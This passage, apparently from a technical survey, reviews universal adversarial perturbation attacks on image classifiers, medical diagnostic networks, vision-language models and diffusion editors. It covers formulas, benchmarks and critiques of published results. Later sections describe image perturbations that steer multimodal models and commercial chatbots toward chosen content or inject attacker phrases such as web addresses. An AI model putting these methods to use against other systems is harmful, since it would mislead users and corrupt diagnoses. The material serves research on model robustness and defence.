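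The percentages more likely refer to layers, although the paper also describes them as shares of the model's parameters. AlexNet's five convolutional layers hold about 6% of its weights, and the first fully connected layer holds about 60%, according to the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list. If the percentages referred to parameters, the 25% and 50% marks would both fall inside that fully connected layer, and an attacker using only complete layers would have the same five in both cases. But the fooling rates differ by almost nine points. Counted by layers, half of AlexNet would mean its first four convolutional layers.

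Other methods can also work from the early layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets' best perturbation for VGG-19 used only the first four convolutional layers, though it needed photographs. TRM-UAP needs no photographs, and on ResNet152, with its loss limited to the early layers, it did two points better than IntriUAP did using the whole network.

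## Fitting the perturbation to real images from another domain

An attacker who has no photographs from the target domain can usually get many from other domains. In the 2020 attack by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, photographs from COCO or Places365 worked almost as well as those from ImageNet. But these photographs were similar to ImageNet's, and the surrogate model had been trained on ImageNet. Other experiments used much less similar images, such as paintings and chest X-rays, and some also used a surrogate that had not been trained on the target's classes.

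### What "cross-domain" can mean

Papers use "cross-domain" for different kinds of attack. An attacker can fit one fixed perturbation to images from another domain and add it to every picture, which makes it a UAP in the strict sense. An attacker can also train a generator, a network that takes a picture and returns a perturbation made for that picture. Some authors call the generator a "universal function" because it needs no new gradient for each picture. But adapting the perturbation to each picture gives the generator an advantage over a fixed perturbation, so the fooling rates of the two attacks aren't comparable.

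The surrogate's training data can also come from another domain. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) used a network trained on CIFAR-10's small images to attack classifiers of bird species and of ImageNet photographs. An attacker can use such a surrogate with either a generator or a fixed perturbation.

### A generator trained on paintings, comics and X-rays

The best-known early experiment is in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019), which trains a generator on paintings. The generator takes a painting x and returns an altered version, clipped so that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. A frozen classifier scores both versions, and the gradient passes back through it to update the generator. The label y is the classifier's own prediction for the original, so the paintings need no labels.

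Ordinary cross-entropy considers only the altered picture. Naseer and colleagues replaced it with a "relativistic" loss, which also uses the scores of the original. With a for the original's logits and a′ for those of the altered picture, the generator learns to maximise

−log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) ).

The loss rises when the score of the original label falls further than the scores of the other classes. An invented example with the classes dog, teapot and bridge shows why this helps. The original picture has logits (5, 1, 0).

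| Stage | Logits of the altered picture | Cross-entropy gradient at "dog" | Relativistic gradient at "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the generator has any effect | (5, 1, 0) | −0.02 | −0.67 |
| Later | (2, 4, 0) | −0.88 | −1.00 |

At the start, the network is almost certain that the picture shows a dog, so cross-entropy gives the generator almost no gradient. The relativistic loss starts from logit differences of zero, which correspond to complete uncertainty, so its gradient is large from the first step. With 1,000 classes, its gradient at the logit for y would start at −0.999. The gradient at this logit is always larger in magnitude than cross-entropy's because y is the class with the highest score on the original image.

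The new loss raised the fooling rate on four other networks by 7 to 9 points when the generator was trained on paintings with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. On VGG-16, for example, the rate rose from 79.21% to 86.95%. Naseer and colleagues think that comparing the two pictures teaches the generator a contrast that doesn't depend on the domain. The larger gradient could explain the gain equally well, since this test used paintings throughout and changed only the loss.

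The next table gives fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set with a budget of 10. Both surrogates had learned from ImageNet.

| Surrogate | Network attacked | Paintings | Comics | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 99.58% | 99.83% | 99.75% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 47.90% | 58.18% | 52.64% |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 | 98.03% | 94.18% | 99.02% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 86.95% | 88.94% | 95.40% |

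Changing the training images matters much less than changing the network. Perturbations trained on comics even transferred better from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 than those trained on ImageNet photographs, although there were only about 50,000 comics and 1.2 million photographs.

### A surrogate that had learned from X-rays

In a harder test, the surrogate was ChexNet, which diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The generator therefore learned from neither ImageNet images nor a classifier of ImageNet's classes.

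| Images used to train the generator | VGG-19, budget 10 | ResNet-50, budget 10 | VGG-19, budget 32 | ResNet-50, budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian noise added instead) | 23.59% | 18.06% | 61.07% | 47.21% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 88.12% | 62.17% |
| Paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 87.08% | 69.05% |
| Comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 87.90% | 71.91% |

The attack beat noise in every case, but by only four points on ResNet-50 with X-rays and a budget of 10. The paper's abstract is misleading because it lists medical images among the sources that fool ImageNet classifiers "with success rates as high as ∼99%" at a budget of 10, when the 99% comes from surrogates trained on ImageNet. The best result with X-rays at that budget is 40.81%. The 88% in the paper's conclusion required a budget of 32, at which noise alone changes 61% of VGG-19's labels.

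Comics and paintings mostly worked better than X-rays, even though ChexNet was trained on X-rays. X-rays have little texture, which ImageNet classifiers rely on heavily. The X-ray set was also the smallest, with about 10,000 images.

### How the 2019 method compares now

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, retested the generator with a perturbation budget of 16. It still made four convolutional networks misclassify 96% to 99% of images, but the error rate was lower on the transformers Swin (68.7%), PiT (44.6%) and ViT (38.3%). The error rate was 42.1% on a network trained to resist perturbations, which means little because even the weakest attacks in the benchmark scored about 40% on it.

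Newer generators also do better when the target's classes differ from those in the training data. In *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) trained several generators on ImageNet and tested them on classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft, with a perturbation budget of 10. Average accuracy fell from 90.81% to 61.91% with the 2019 method, to 29.23% with one from 2022 and to 20.25% with their own. Many newer methods disturb a middle layer of the surrogate, where networks for different tasks respond similarly, and do not use its final scores.

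The borrowed dataset may also need to be large. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a generator on 5,794 bird photographs and found that it transferred poorly to CIFAR. They recommend a large dataset such as ImageNet. However, their surrogate model in this test was also trained on birds, and that narrow training may have contributed to the poor transfer as much as the small number of photographs did.

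### Data leakage and CD-MTA

A targeted attack is harder to transfer across domains than an untargeted one. To make a classifier label images as "hen", the attacker needs some information about what the classifier recognizes as a hen. An untargeted attack only has to disrupt the classifier's original prediction.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, argue that earlier cross-domain targeted attacks got information about the target classes from data that the attacker supposedly lacked. For example, researchers would train a generator on paintings but compute its loss with a classifier trained on the dataset they later attacked, so the generator learned about the target classes through the classifier's weights. Gonçalves and colleagues call this data leakage. Some methods also learned the appearance of the target class directly from the target dataset's images.

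They include the 2019 method in this criticism. The criticism applies to the results with ImageNet-trained surrogates but not to the ChexNet experiment, which Naseer and colleagues presented as a separate and harder setting.

Their own method, CD-MTA (Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack), describes the target with a picture. The generator takes the picture to be altered and one example of the target class, x_t, and learns to minimise

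10 · [1 − cos(f(x′), f(x_t))] + [1 − cos(E(x′), E(x_t))].

Here x′ is the altered image, f gives the responses of a middle layer of the surrogate, and E is the generator's encoder. Both terms make the features of x′ resemble those of the example, and neither depends on a class. A middle layer worked better than the logits, probably because the surrogate's last layers are too specialised to its training classes.

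CD-MTA makes a new perturbation for each input and needs a picture of the target class, so it is neither universal nor free of target data. Gonçalves and colleagues consider it reasonable to require a picture, because someone who wants to impersonate a particular user of a face-recognition system will normally have a photograph of that person.

They trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes and aimed it at the other 800, with a perturbation budget of 16. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 itself assigned 63.31% of the perturbed images to the chosen class, ResNet-152 assigned 56.90% and ViT 8.87%. This test also has some leakage, because the surrogate can recognise the 800 classes left out of the generator's training, so its middle layers must have learned from them.

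The tests on other datasets avoid this problem. The table shows how often the classifier chose the intended class, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. CGNC and GAKer are earlier targeted generators; CGNC uses text to specify the target class, and GAKer uses a picture.

| Dataset attacked | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.54% | 1.14% | 9.07% |
| Cars | 0.56% | 0.48% | 8.87% |
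| Aircraft | 1.74% | 1.18% | 13.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.86% | 3.60% | 11.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00% | 0.82% | 4.02% |
| STL-10 | 10.24% | 3.90% | 6.69% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.87% | 2.00% | 19.26% |

Gonçalves and colleagues call these results modest. CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN have ten classes each, so an attack that made a classifier assign every image to the same class would hit the intended class 10% of the time. CD-MTA scores barely above 10% on CIFAR-10 and below it on STL-10. Its results on birds, cars and aircraft are more convincing, because those datasets have far more classes and the older methods scored close to chance.

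Another test supports the claim that the older generators depend on the classes they learned. Gonçalves and colleagues used CGNC, GAKer and CD-MTA to target the 800 unseen classes. With CGNC and GAKer, classifiers assigned about 30% of the misclassified images to one of the 200 training classes. The share was about 20% with random noise and similar to that with CD-MTA.

### UnivIntruder: one fixed perturbation from CLIP

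*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes UnivIntruder, which produces a single targeted perturbation without a surrogate trained on the target model's dataset. It instead uses CLIP, a public model that gives matching images and texts similar embeddings. The attacker also needs a public collection of labelled images and the names of the target model's classes.

For each public image x with the label y, the program computes how δ moves the image's embedding:

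d = E_I(T(x + δ)) − E_I(x).

E_I is CLIP's image encoder and T a random transformation. For each class name c of the target model, the program then compares this movement with the step from the image's own label to c:

s_c = cos( d, E_T(c) − E_T(y) ),

where E_T is the text encoder. Finally, with t for the target class and n running over the other class names, it minimises

−log( exp(s_t) / (exp(s_t) + Σₙ exp(sₙ)) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

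If the label is "car" and the target is "hen", δ should shift the image's embedding in the direction from "car" to "hen" in the text embeddings. The shift should also match this direction better than it matches the directions to the other classes. To make the text embeddings depend less on wording, the program averages them over phrases such as "a photo of a hen" and "a blurry image of a hen".

Using differences corrects for biases that the public images introduce into CLIP's embeddings. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for blue tint and one for resemblance to a hen, and all the public images are bluish.

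| Picture | Without δ | With δ | Difference | Cosine of "with δ" to "hen", (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluish | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.55 |
| Normal | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 |

If the program compared the embeddings themselves with "hen", it could improve the bluish picture's score by removing the tint, which would be useless on normal pictures. The difference is the same for both pictures, so correcting the colour does not improve δ's score. This works only to the extent that a bias adds the same amount to both embeddings, which Xu and colleagues assume.

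They removed one component at a time to measure its effect. The table gives the share of pictures classified as the target class at a perturbation budget of 32, averaged over a ResNet, a VGG, a MobileNet and a ViT.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 96.7% | 94.8% | 73.0% |
| Embeddings in place of differences | 97.0% | 86.9% | 57.8% |
| Without the names of other classes | 75.3% | 71.8% | 18.8% |
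| Without random transformations | 41.7% | 42.3% | 5.2% |

The bias correction made no difference on CIFAR-10 and mattered most on ImageNet. In a further test on CIFAR-100, it mattered more as the public collection got smaller. This fits its purpose, since a small collection is more likely to be lopsided.

The transformations had the largest effect. They slightly rotate, shift or rescale the perturbed picture, or flip it, and blank out three random rectangles. Lee and colleagues found that such changes can weaken a perturbation against the surrogate used to make it. UnivIntruder never attacks its surrogate, CLIP, so it loses little if δ fits CLIP less exactly.

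### UnivIntruder's success rates and budget

The headline figures of 85% on ImageNet and over 99% on CIFAR-10 are for the most vulnerable network tested on each dataset. Both required a perturbation budget of 32, over three times the usual 10. Across 23 ImageNet networks, the rate averaged 67.14% and was lowest on a Swin transformer, at 27.54%. Halving the budget to 16 reduced the CIFAR-10 average from about 96% to 71.1%.

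These are targeted success rates, which are stricter than fooling rates. The next table compares UnivIntruder with other targeted attacks on ImageNet, using averages over seven families of networks. CleanSheet also uses a fixed perturbation, but it requires surrogate models trained on the target's own dataset.

| Attack | Surrogate | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivIntruder | CLIP | 30.4% | 69.7% |
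| CGNC | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 28.5% | 66.9% |
| CGNC | CLIP | 3.8% | 28.2% |
| CleanSheet | Several networks trained on ImageNet | 10.7% | 52.9% |

UnivIntruder performs about as well as a generator whose surrogate was trained on ImageNet, and much better than the same generator with CLIP as its surrogate. This is a strong result for a fixed perturbation, but at a budget of 16 the attack succeeds on only 14.1% of images against ViT and 12.7% against Swin.

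The larger budget also makes the perturbation easier to see. Xu and colleagues asked ten volunteers with expertise in the field to inspect perturbed images. At a budget of 16, the volunteers judged the perturbation invisible in 64.5% of samples. At 32, it was mostly visible, although they called only 32.7% of the images abnormal.

The results also depend on the target class. At a budget of 32, the average was 69.7% for "hen" but 23.0% for "labrador retriever". Xu and colleagues suggest that classifiers recognise some classes by colours or broad shapes that a perturbation can't easily imitate.

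The public images were more like the target images than paintings or X-rays are. For the attack on ImageNet, Xu and colleagues took them from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection to which ImageNet belongs, after removing the 1,000 target classes. The attacker needs no target images because CLIP's developers had already trained it on similar ones, in a huge set of captioned web pictures that must include many from target classes such as hens.

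When CLIP has learned too little about the target, the attacker needs examples again. In a test on the faces of 83 celebrities, using only their names worked poorly, but four photographs of each person raised the success rate above 90%. For this task the program also stretched and rotated the perturbation to fit each face, so the attacker no longer added exactly the same pattern to every picture.

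In tests published in 2025, a perturbation aimed at "hen" was added to 100 pictures with a budget of 16. Four commercial image-search services returned hens or related results for 53% to 84% of the perturbed pictures, and three chatbots of the time (Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) named a hen for 54% to 80%.

### Natural photographs against medical classifiers

Attacks on diagnostic networks that need target data may be hard to carry out because hospitals rarely publish their scans. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) tests whether a white-box attack can use ordinary photographs instead.

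The networks sorted skin lesions into seven classes, sorted retinal scans into four, and detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. All had been pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on medical images. Minagi and colleagues fitted one fixed perturbation per network to 100,000 photographs from either ImageNet or Open Images, another public collection. They compared these with perturbations that Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto had fitted to the medical training images for *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (2021).

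The perturbation budget is 4% of the size of an average image for skin lesions and X-rays, and 8% for retinal scans. For the first two tasks, the budget limits the perturbation's overall length, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for a per-pixel budget of 10.

On Inception V3, perturbations fitted to photographs changed about 80% of labels for skin lesions and about 50% for X-rays, with similar results from ImageNet and Open Images. For retinal scans, ImageNet gave about 60% and Open Images about 40%. Perturbations fitted to medical images changed more labels on all three tasks.

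The 50% result on X-rays comes from how the network labels photographs. It labelled about 80% of them "pneumonia", so the easiest way to change most labels during fitting was to push every image towards "normal". Half of the test X-rays were already normal and kept that label, while the pneumonia cases changed. The attack could therefore hardly exceed 50%, but it caused the dangerous kind of error, making sick patients appear healthy.

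Targeted perturbations fitted to ImageNet photographs often worked as well as those fitted to medical images. The table shows the share of test images assigned to the target class. The last column gives the range for random perturbations for comparison, because many images already belong to the target class.

| Target class | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
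| Skin: melanoma | 97.1% | 96.0% | 10.5% | 9–15% |
| Retina: abnormal blood vessels | 99.2% | 35.5% | 98.3% | 25–27% |
| X-ray: normal | 97.6% | 100% | 95.7% | 54–56% |
| X-ray: pneumonia | 60.0% | 75.3% | 72.3% | 44–46% |

With medical images, all of these rates were above 97%. The weak results for pneumonia have the same cause as the 50% limit. The network already classified most photographs as pneumonia, so the program seldom updated the perturbation. Minagi and colleagues suggest that a more balanced mix of predicted labels might help. An attacker could get this mix without any medical images by running the photographs through the network and selecting among them by predicted label.

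### The role of shared pretrained weights

Minagi and colleagues expected perturbations fitted to photographs to work because medical training changes pretrained weights only a little. A network pretrained on photographs may therefore still respond to them much as it did before medical training. To test this, they trained Inception V3 on each medical task from random weights and repeated the untargeted attack with twice the budget.

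| Images used for fitting | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
| None (random perturbation) | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

For skin lesions, the results support their explanation. Perturbations fitted to photographs now changed only 50% of labels, compared with about 80% at half the budget on the pretrained network. Those fitted to medical images still changed over 90%.

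The X-ray results are less clear. Perturbations fitted to photographs fooled the new network much less often than the pretrained one, but so did those fitted to medical images, which had fooled the pretrained network almost every time. On both networks, photographs achieved about half the fooling rate of medical images, so the new network seems harder to fool in general. For retinal scans, photographs worked as well as medical images even without pretraining. Shared weights therefore help the attacker on some tasks but aren't necessary.

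Training from random weights also has drawbacks as a defence. It took six times as many passes through the data and reached 79.2% accuracy on skin lesions, compared with 87.7% for the pretrained network. Accuracy on the other two tasks hardly changed.

Shared weights could also have helped the 2019 generator that used ChexNet as its surrogate. Developers of medical classifiers commonly start from ImageNet weights. If ChexNet's developers did so, the surrogate was trained on ImageNet before it was trained on X-rays, and the experiment separated the two domains less than it appears to. Testing a surrogate trained only on X-rays would show how much of the transfer remains without ImageNet weights.

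## Perturbations for vision-language models and image editors

Depending on the task, a vision-language model may pick the caption that best fits a picture, answer a question about it, or edit it to follow a prompt. Many of these models have no fixed list of labels, so an attacker needs a measure of error other than a changed label. It can be based on the model's embeddings, the text it generates or, in an image editor, the layers that combine the picture with the prompt. UnivIntruder already used CLIP's embeddings this way, though mostly to attack ordinary classifiers.

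Success is also harder to define. A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, but a vision-language model can correctly describe the same photograph as "a dog on a sofa" or "a brown dog resting indoors". An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer also gains little from changing the output to some other answer.

### HRA: one pattern for pictures and one word for captions

Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a dog a similarity of 0.31 to the caption "a dog on a sofa" and 0.18 to "a parked bus". A perturbation succeeds if a wrong caption ends up with the highest score. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, introduced a method for this called HRA. The same three researchers had earlier made ETU, which changes only pictures, whereas HRA also changes captions. Its image perturbation δ maximises

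Σᵢ [ D(E_I(xᵢ + δ), E_I(xᵢ)) + D(E_I(xᵢ + δ), E_T(yᵢ)) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 12.

Here yᵢ is the caption of picture xᵢ, E_I and E_T are the surrogate's image and text encoders, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term moves the picture's embedding away from its original position, and the second moves it away from the caption's embedding. Neither term depends on how the target model later uses the embeddings.

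Each update of δ combines the current gradient, nine-tenths of the previous one, and a tenth of the average gradient from a few trial steps ahead. (The paper's formula adds this last term, but its algorithm subtracts it.) The aim is to keep δ from settling on a solution that works only on the surrogate.

The program looks for a single word to insert into every caption. It hides each word of a caption in turn and measures how far the caption's embedding moves. The most important words become candidates. It then tries them in other captions and keeps the one that shifts the embeddings most overall. In the stronger version of the attack, this word replaces the most important word of every caption.

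The next table separates the two parts. It gives average success rates on six models other than the surrogate, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. An attack succeeds when the model no longer ranks a correct match first.

| What the attack changes | Finding a picture's caption | Finding a caption's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only (ETU) | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| Pictures only (HRA) | 40.5% | 51.4% |
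| One word per caption (HRA) | 35.6% | 67.1% |
| Both (HRA) | 60.7% | 81.5% |

HRA's image perturbation transfers better than ETU's, but much of HRA's overall lead comes from the word it changes in the caption. When the model searches for a picture from a caption, changing that one word disrupts the results more than perturbing every picture. This result is weaker than it looks, because the new word can change the scene the caption describes. If "bus" replaces "dog" in "a dog on a sofa", a model that returns a different picture may be right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that readers can notice the inserted word. The attacker also needs control over the text, which someone who only posts pictures online doesn't have.

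Most of the benefit from combining gradients comes from ordinary momentum. For finding captions, the average over the same six models was 49.6% without momentum, 56.8% with ordinary momentum and 60.7% with the trial steps. Looking two steps ahead increased the training time from 229 to 553 seconds.

### What HRA loses when the dataset changes

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues fitted and tested the perturbations on Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with five captions each. In another experiment, they fitted the perturbations on RefCOCO+, in which each short phrase identifies one object in a photograph, and again tested them on Flickr30K. The surrogate was a version of ALBEF in both cases. The table shows how often the attack kept a model from finding a picture's caption.

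| Target model | HRA, fitted to Flickr30K | HRA, fitted to RefCOCO+ | ETU, fitted to Flickr30K | ETU, fitted to RefCOCO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 91.8% | 46.5% | 83.0% | 16.0% |
| TCL | 65.1% | 41.3% | 33.0% | 11.5% |
| CLIP, ResNet50 | 60.3% | 46.0% | 26.6% | 20.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 41.0% | 28.8% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 41.1% | 30.7% | 13.0% | 11.4% |

HRA lost 45 points on ALBEF, 24 on TCL, and 10 to 14 on the CLIP models. ETU, which has no inserted word to compensate, lost 67 points on ALBEF.

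The new photographs are probably not the main cause of these drops. Among ImageNet classifiers, changing from one collection of everyday photographs to another lowered a good fitting method's score by less than three points. Here the task also changed, from matching captions to locating objects, and developers normally retrain a model for each task. If Zhang and colleagues used ALBEF's object-locating version as the surrogate, the ALBEF in the table's first row was no longer the same network, which would explain why it shows by far the largest drop. An experiment that kept the surrogate weights and changed only the photographs would settle the question.

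Captioning shows the effect of the image perturbation more clearly, because the model receives no caption that an attacker could alter. Zhang and colleagues fitted perturbations to Flickr30K and tested them on BLIP, a captioning model, with photographs from MSCOCO. They scored BLIP with CIDEr, which compares its captions with ones written by people. With CLIP as the surrogate, HRA lowered the score from 131.4 to 106.6, and ETU lowered it to 114.8. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the two methods were almost equal, at 108.2 and 109.3. The perturbations made BLIP's captions worse but far from useless.

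### LAMP: when a model sees several pictures at once

Some models answer questions about a set of pictures, such as which of two streets looks more prosperous. An attacker who posts pictures online can't know how many others a model will be given with them, or in what order. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for this case. It fits two perturbations, each with a budget of 12. The attacker adds these to two pictures in the set and leaves the rest clean.

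The fitting uses the text that the surrogate generates. A language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability of the correct token at position i, one part of LAMP's loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 − pᵢ),

averaged over N tokens. The program minimises this by making correct tokens less likely. A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 2.30 and one with 0.1 contributes only 0.11, so the fitting concentrates on answers that the model is still getting right.

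Four further terms act inside the model. Two push its internal values and its attention (the weights for how much each token draws on the others) away from their normal patterns. A third, "contagious" term makes the tokens of the clean pictures and the text draw more heavily on those of the perturbed pictures, so the damage spreads. The last term weakens the link between a picture and its number in the prompt, such as "image 2", so the attack depends less on position.

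Ishmam and colleagues fitted the perturbations to 17,000 samples from Mantis-Instruct, a training set of questions about several pictures, with Mantis-CLIP as the surrogate model. They tested the perturbations on Mantis-CLIP and six other models: Mantis-SIGLIP, Mantis-Idefics2, VILA-1.5, LLaVA-v1.6, Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen-2.5. The table gives the average share of wrong answers over all seven.

| Benchmark | Strongest earlier attack | LAMP |
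|---|---|---|
| Mantis-Eval | 59.4% | 77.7% |
| NLVR2 | 39.4% | 59.7% |
| BLINK | 66.9% | 85.7% |
| Q-Bench | 52.5% | 76.0% |
| MVBench | 63.1% | 80.0% |
| Average | 56.3% | 75.8% |

LAMP leads consistently, by an average of 18 points on Mantis-Eval, BLINK and MVBench, which the paper describes as held out, and by about 22 on the other two benchmarks.

The rates themselves are harder to interpret. LAMP scored 71.9% on its own surrogate and 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat, although perturbations usually weaken on models they were not made for. The earlier attacks show the same pattern. One likely reason is that the figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. The Mantis models, which are built for sets of pictures, probably make fewer such mistakes. On NLVR2, where each statement is true or false, guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. LAMP's 52.7% on Mantis-CLIP therefore means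 the model did no better than chance. The attack seriously damaged the model's accuracy but did not control its answers.

It is also unclear how much the contagious term contributes. In the paper's main comparison, removing it lowers the success rate on Mantis-Eval from 73.4% to 70.3%, but an appendix lists the rate without it as 61.1%. With only the loss on generated text, the attack reached 59.6%, slightly above the best earlier attack on that model and benchmark. Adding the other four terms raised the rate by about 14 points on Mantis-Eval and 22 on NLVR2.

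The attack was clearly weaker with one perturbed picture than with two, but perturbing more than two made little difference. It worked best when the first two pictures in the set were perturbed and worst when the first and last were, so its success still depends somewhat on position.

### VisInject: a disturbed answer is rarely the intended one

LAMP succeeds if it makes a model's answers wrong, but an attacker may want the model to repeat a particular web address or advertisement. Counting every changed answer as a success would hide how often that happens. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) separately measured how often answers changed and how often they contained the attacker's content.

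Liu and Lao's pipeline joins two existing methods. The first makes a universal image, a complete picture meant to get several surrogate models to output a chosen phrase whatever the user asks. Liu and Lao fitted it using the models, the phrase and a pool of 60 ordinary questions, without any photographs. They made one universal image for each combination of seven phrases and three sets of surrogates, 21 in total. The second method is a public network called AnyAttack, which converts each universal image into a faint pattern with a budget of 16. They added each pattern to seven photographs and screenshots, producing 147 altered images. Only the first stage is data-free, because AnyAttack's developers had trained it on COCO photographs.

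Liu and Lao then asked four small open models 15 questions and compared each answer with the one for the clean picture. Each model was tested on perturbations built using that model as a surrogate, which favours the attacker. The results cover 6,615 pairs of answers.

| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wording clearly changed, by automatic text comparison | about 4,390 | 66.4% |
| Content substantially changed, as judged by a language model | about 3,080 | 46.6% |
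| Any content related to the intended phrase | 50 | 0.756% |
| The phrase itself, word for word | 2 | 0.030% |

By the broadest definition of each, the attack disturbed an answer almost 90 times as often as it inserted anything related to the target.

The 66.4% figure averages three models that gave a differently worded answer in 98.6% to 100% of pairs with a fourth, BLIP-2, that did so in none of its 2,205. The language-model judge found substantial changes in 56% to 79% of the three models' answers, so many of the differences were only in wording. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would help, because harmless alterations can also change generated text.

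BLIP-2's result is odd, given that Liu and Lao included it among the surrogates. They suggest that AnyAttack may discard whatever part of the universal image affects BLIP-2. BLIP-2 also shrinks the picture and compresses it into 32 summary vectors, which they say could remove the pattern, or the other surrogates may have dominated the fitting. Showing BLIP-2 the universal image directly would test the first explanation, but Liu and Lao leave that for later work. A score of exactly zero might also come from a fault in the set-up, which they could check by confirming that BLIP-2 gives different answers for different clean pictures.

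The intended content appeared most often on a scanned bill (1.38% of pairs) and a screenshot of computer code (1.16%). Liu and Lao conclude that the attack works best on pictures that already contain similar text. That fits the strongest cases, including both exact matches, which came from the code screenshot, but not the weaker ones. The four documents and screenshots averaged 0.77% and the three photographs 0.74%, and a screenshot of a chat had none. Some of the 50 cases may also be coincidences, since a garbled description of a bill could easily include an account number.

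These numbers come from one pipeline, whose second stage probably loses most of the phrase. Other fixed perturbations have steered models more successfully towards a broad idea, such as UnivIntruder's hen, than this one did towards an exact phrase. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation, adapted from a few source images, that steers any picture towards a chosen target. On pictures outside the fitting set, its success rate was 23.7 points higher than the strongest earlier universal method's on GPT-4o and 19.9 points higher on Gemini 2.0. Getting a model to mention a familiar object is easier than getting it to write a given sentence, so success rates for the two aren't directly comparable.

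### Universal image immunisation: protecting pictures from editing

A perturbation used for protection only needs to disrupt. Someone who publishes a photograph may want to stop others from altering it with a diffusion model, which edits a picture by adding noise and then removing it, guided by a text prompt. Earlier protective methods computed a separate perturbation for each photograph. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* uses the same perturbation for all photographs, so protecting a new one only requires adding that perturbation to it.

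The method makes the editor treat every photograph as a picture of something else, such as a tiger. Its losses act on the model's cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. Write C_ℓ(x, t) for the output of layer ℓ with image x and prompt t, and let x* and t* be a picture of a tiger and the prompt that names it. The first loss, semantic injection, is

L_inj = Σ_ℓ ‖C_ℓ(x + δ, t*) − C_ℓ(x*, t*)‖².

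Minimising it makes the protected photograph produce the same internal response as the tiger. The second loss, source suppression, uses the photograph's own description t:

L_sup = −Σ_ℓ ‖C_ℓ(x + δ, t) − C_ℓ(x, t)‖².

Because of the minus sign, minimising this loss drives the response away from that of the unprotected photograph. The program computes the gradient at five noise levels, sums the results, moves δ one step against the sign of the total and clips δ to a budget of 10.

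If a user then asks the editor to turn the bus in a protected photograph into a truck, the editor works from a mixture of the prompt and the tiger and largely ignores the bus. The protection succeeds if the result no longer preserves the original, whether or not it looks like a tiger. Edits of protected photographs also resembled edits of the perturbation alone, much as a universal perturbation can dominate a classifier's logits.

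### Protection fitted without photographs

The data-free version replaces photographs with jigsaw images like TRM-UAP's. It keeps only the injection loss, because suppression needs a photograph with recognisable content and a prompt that describes it, and jigsaw images have neither. The researchers generated the single target picture with Stable Diffusion from a short prompt, so this version uses no real images.

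They fitted perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on the same model with 500 generated pictures from ten classes. In the table, LPIPS measures how different the edits of a picture look with and without protection, so higher is better for the defender. CLIP similarity compares the original picture with its edited version, so lower is better.

| Images used for fitting | Losses | LPIPS | CLIP similarity |
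|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 0.744 |
| Jigsaws | Injection | 0.557 | 0.685 |
| 10 real images | Both | 0.517 | 0.696 |
| 100 real images | Both | 0.564 | 0.686 |
| 1,000 real images | Both | 0.575 | 0.682 |
| 10,000 real images | Injection | 0.585 | 0.680 |
| 10,000 real images | Both | 0.606 | 0.673 |

Jigsaws worked about as well as 100 real images. They achieved 83% of the reduction in CLIP similarity that 10,000 real images did. Slightly more than half of the LPIPS gap between these two versions comes from the real images, and the rest from the suppression loss. The small sets probably also meant fewer updates, which may make them look worse than they are.

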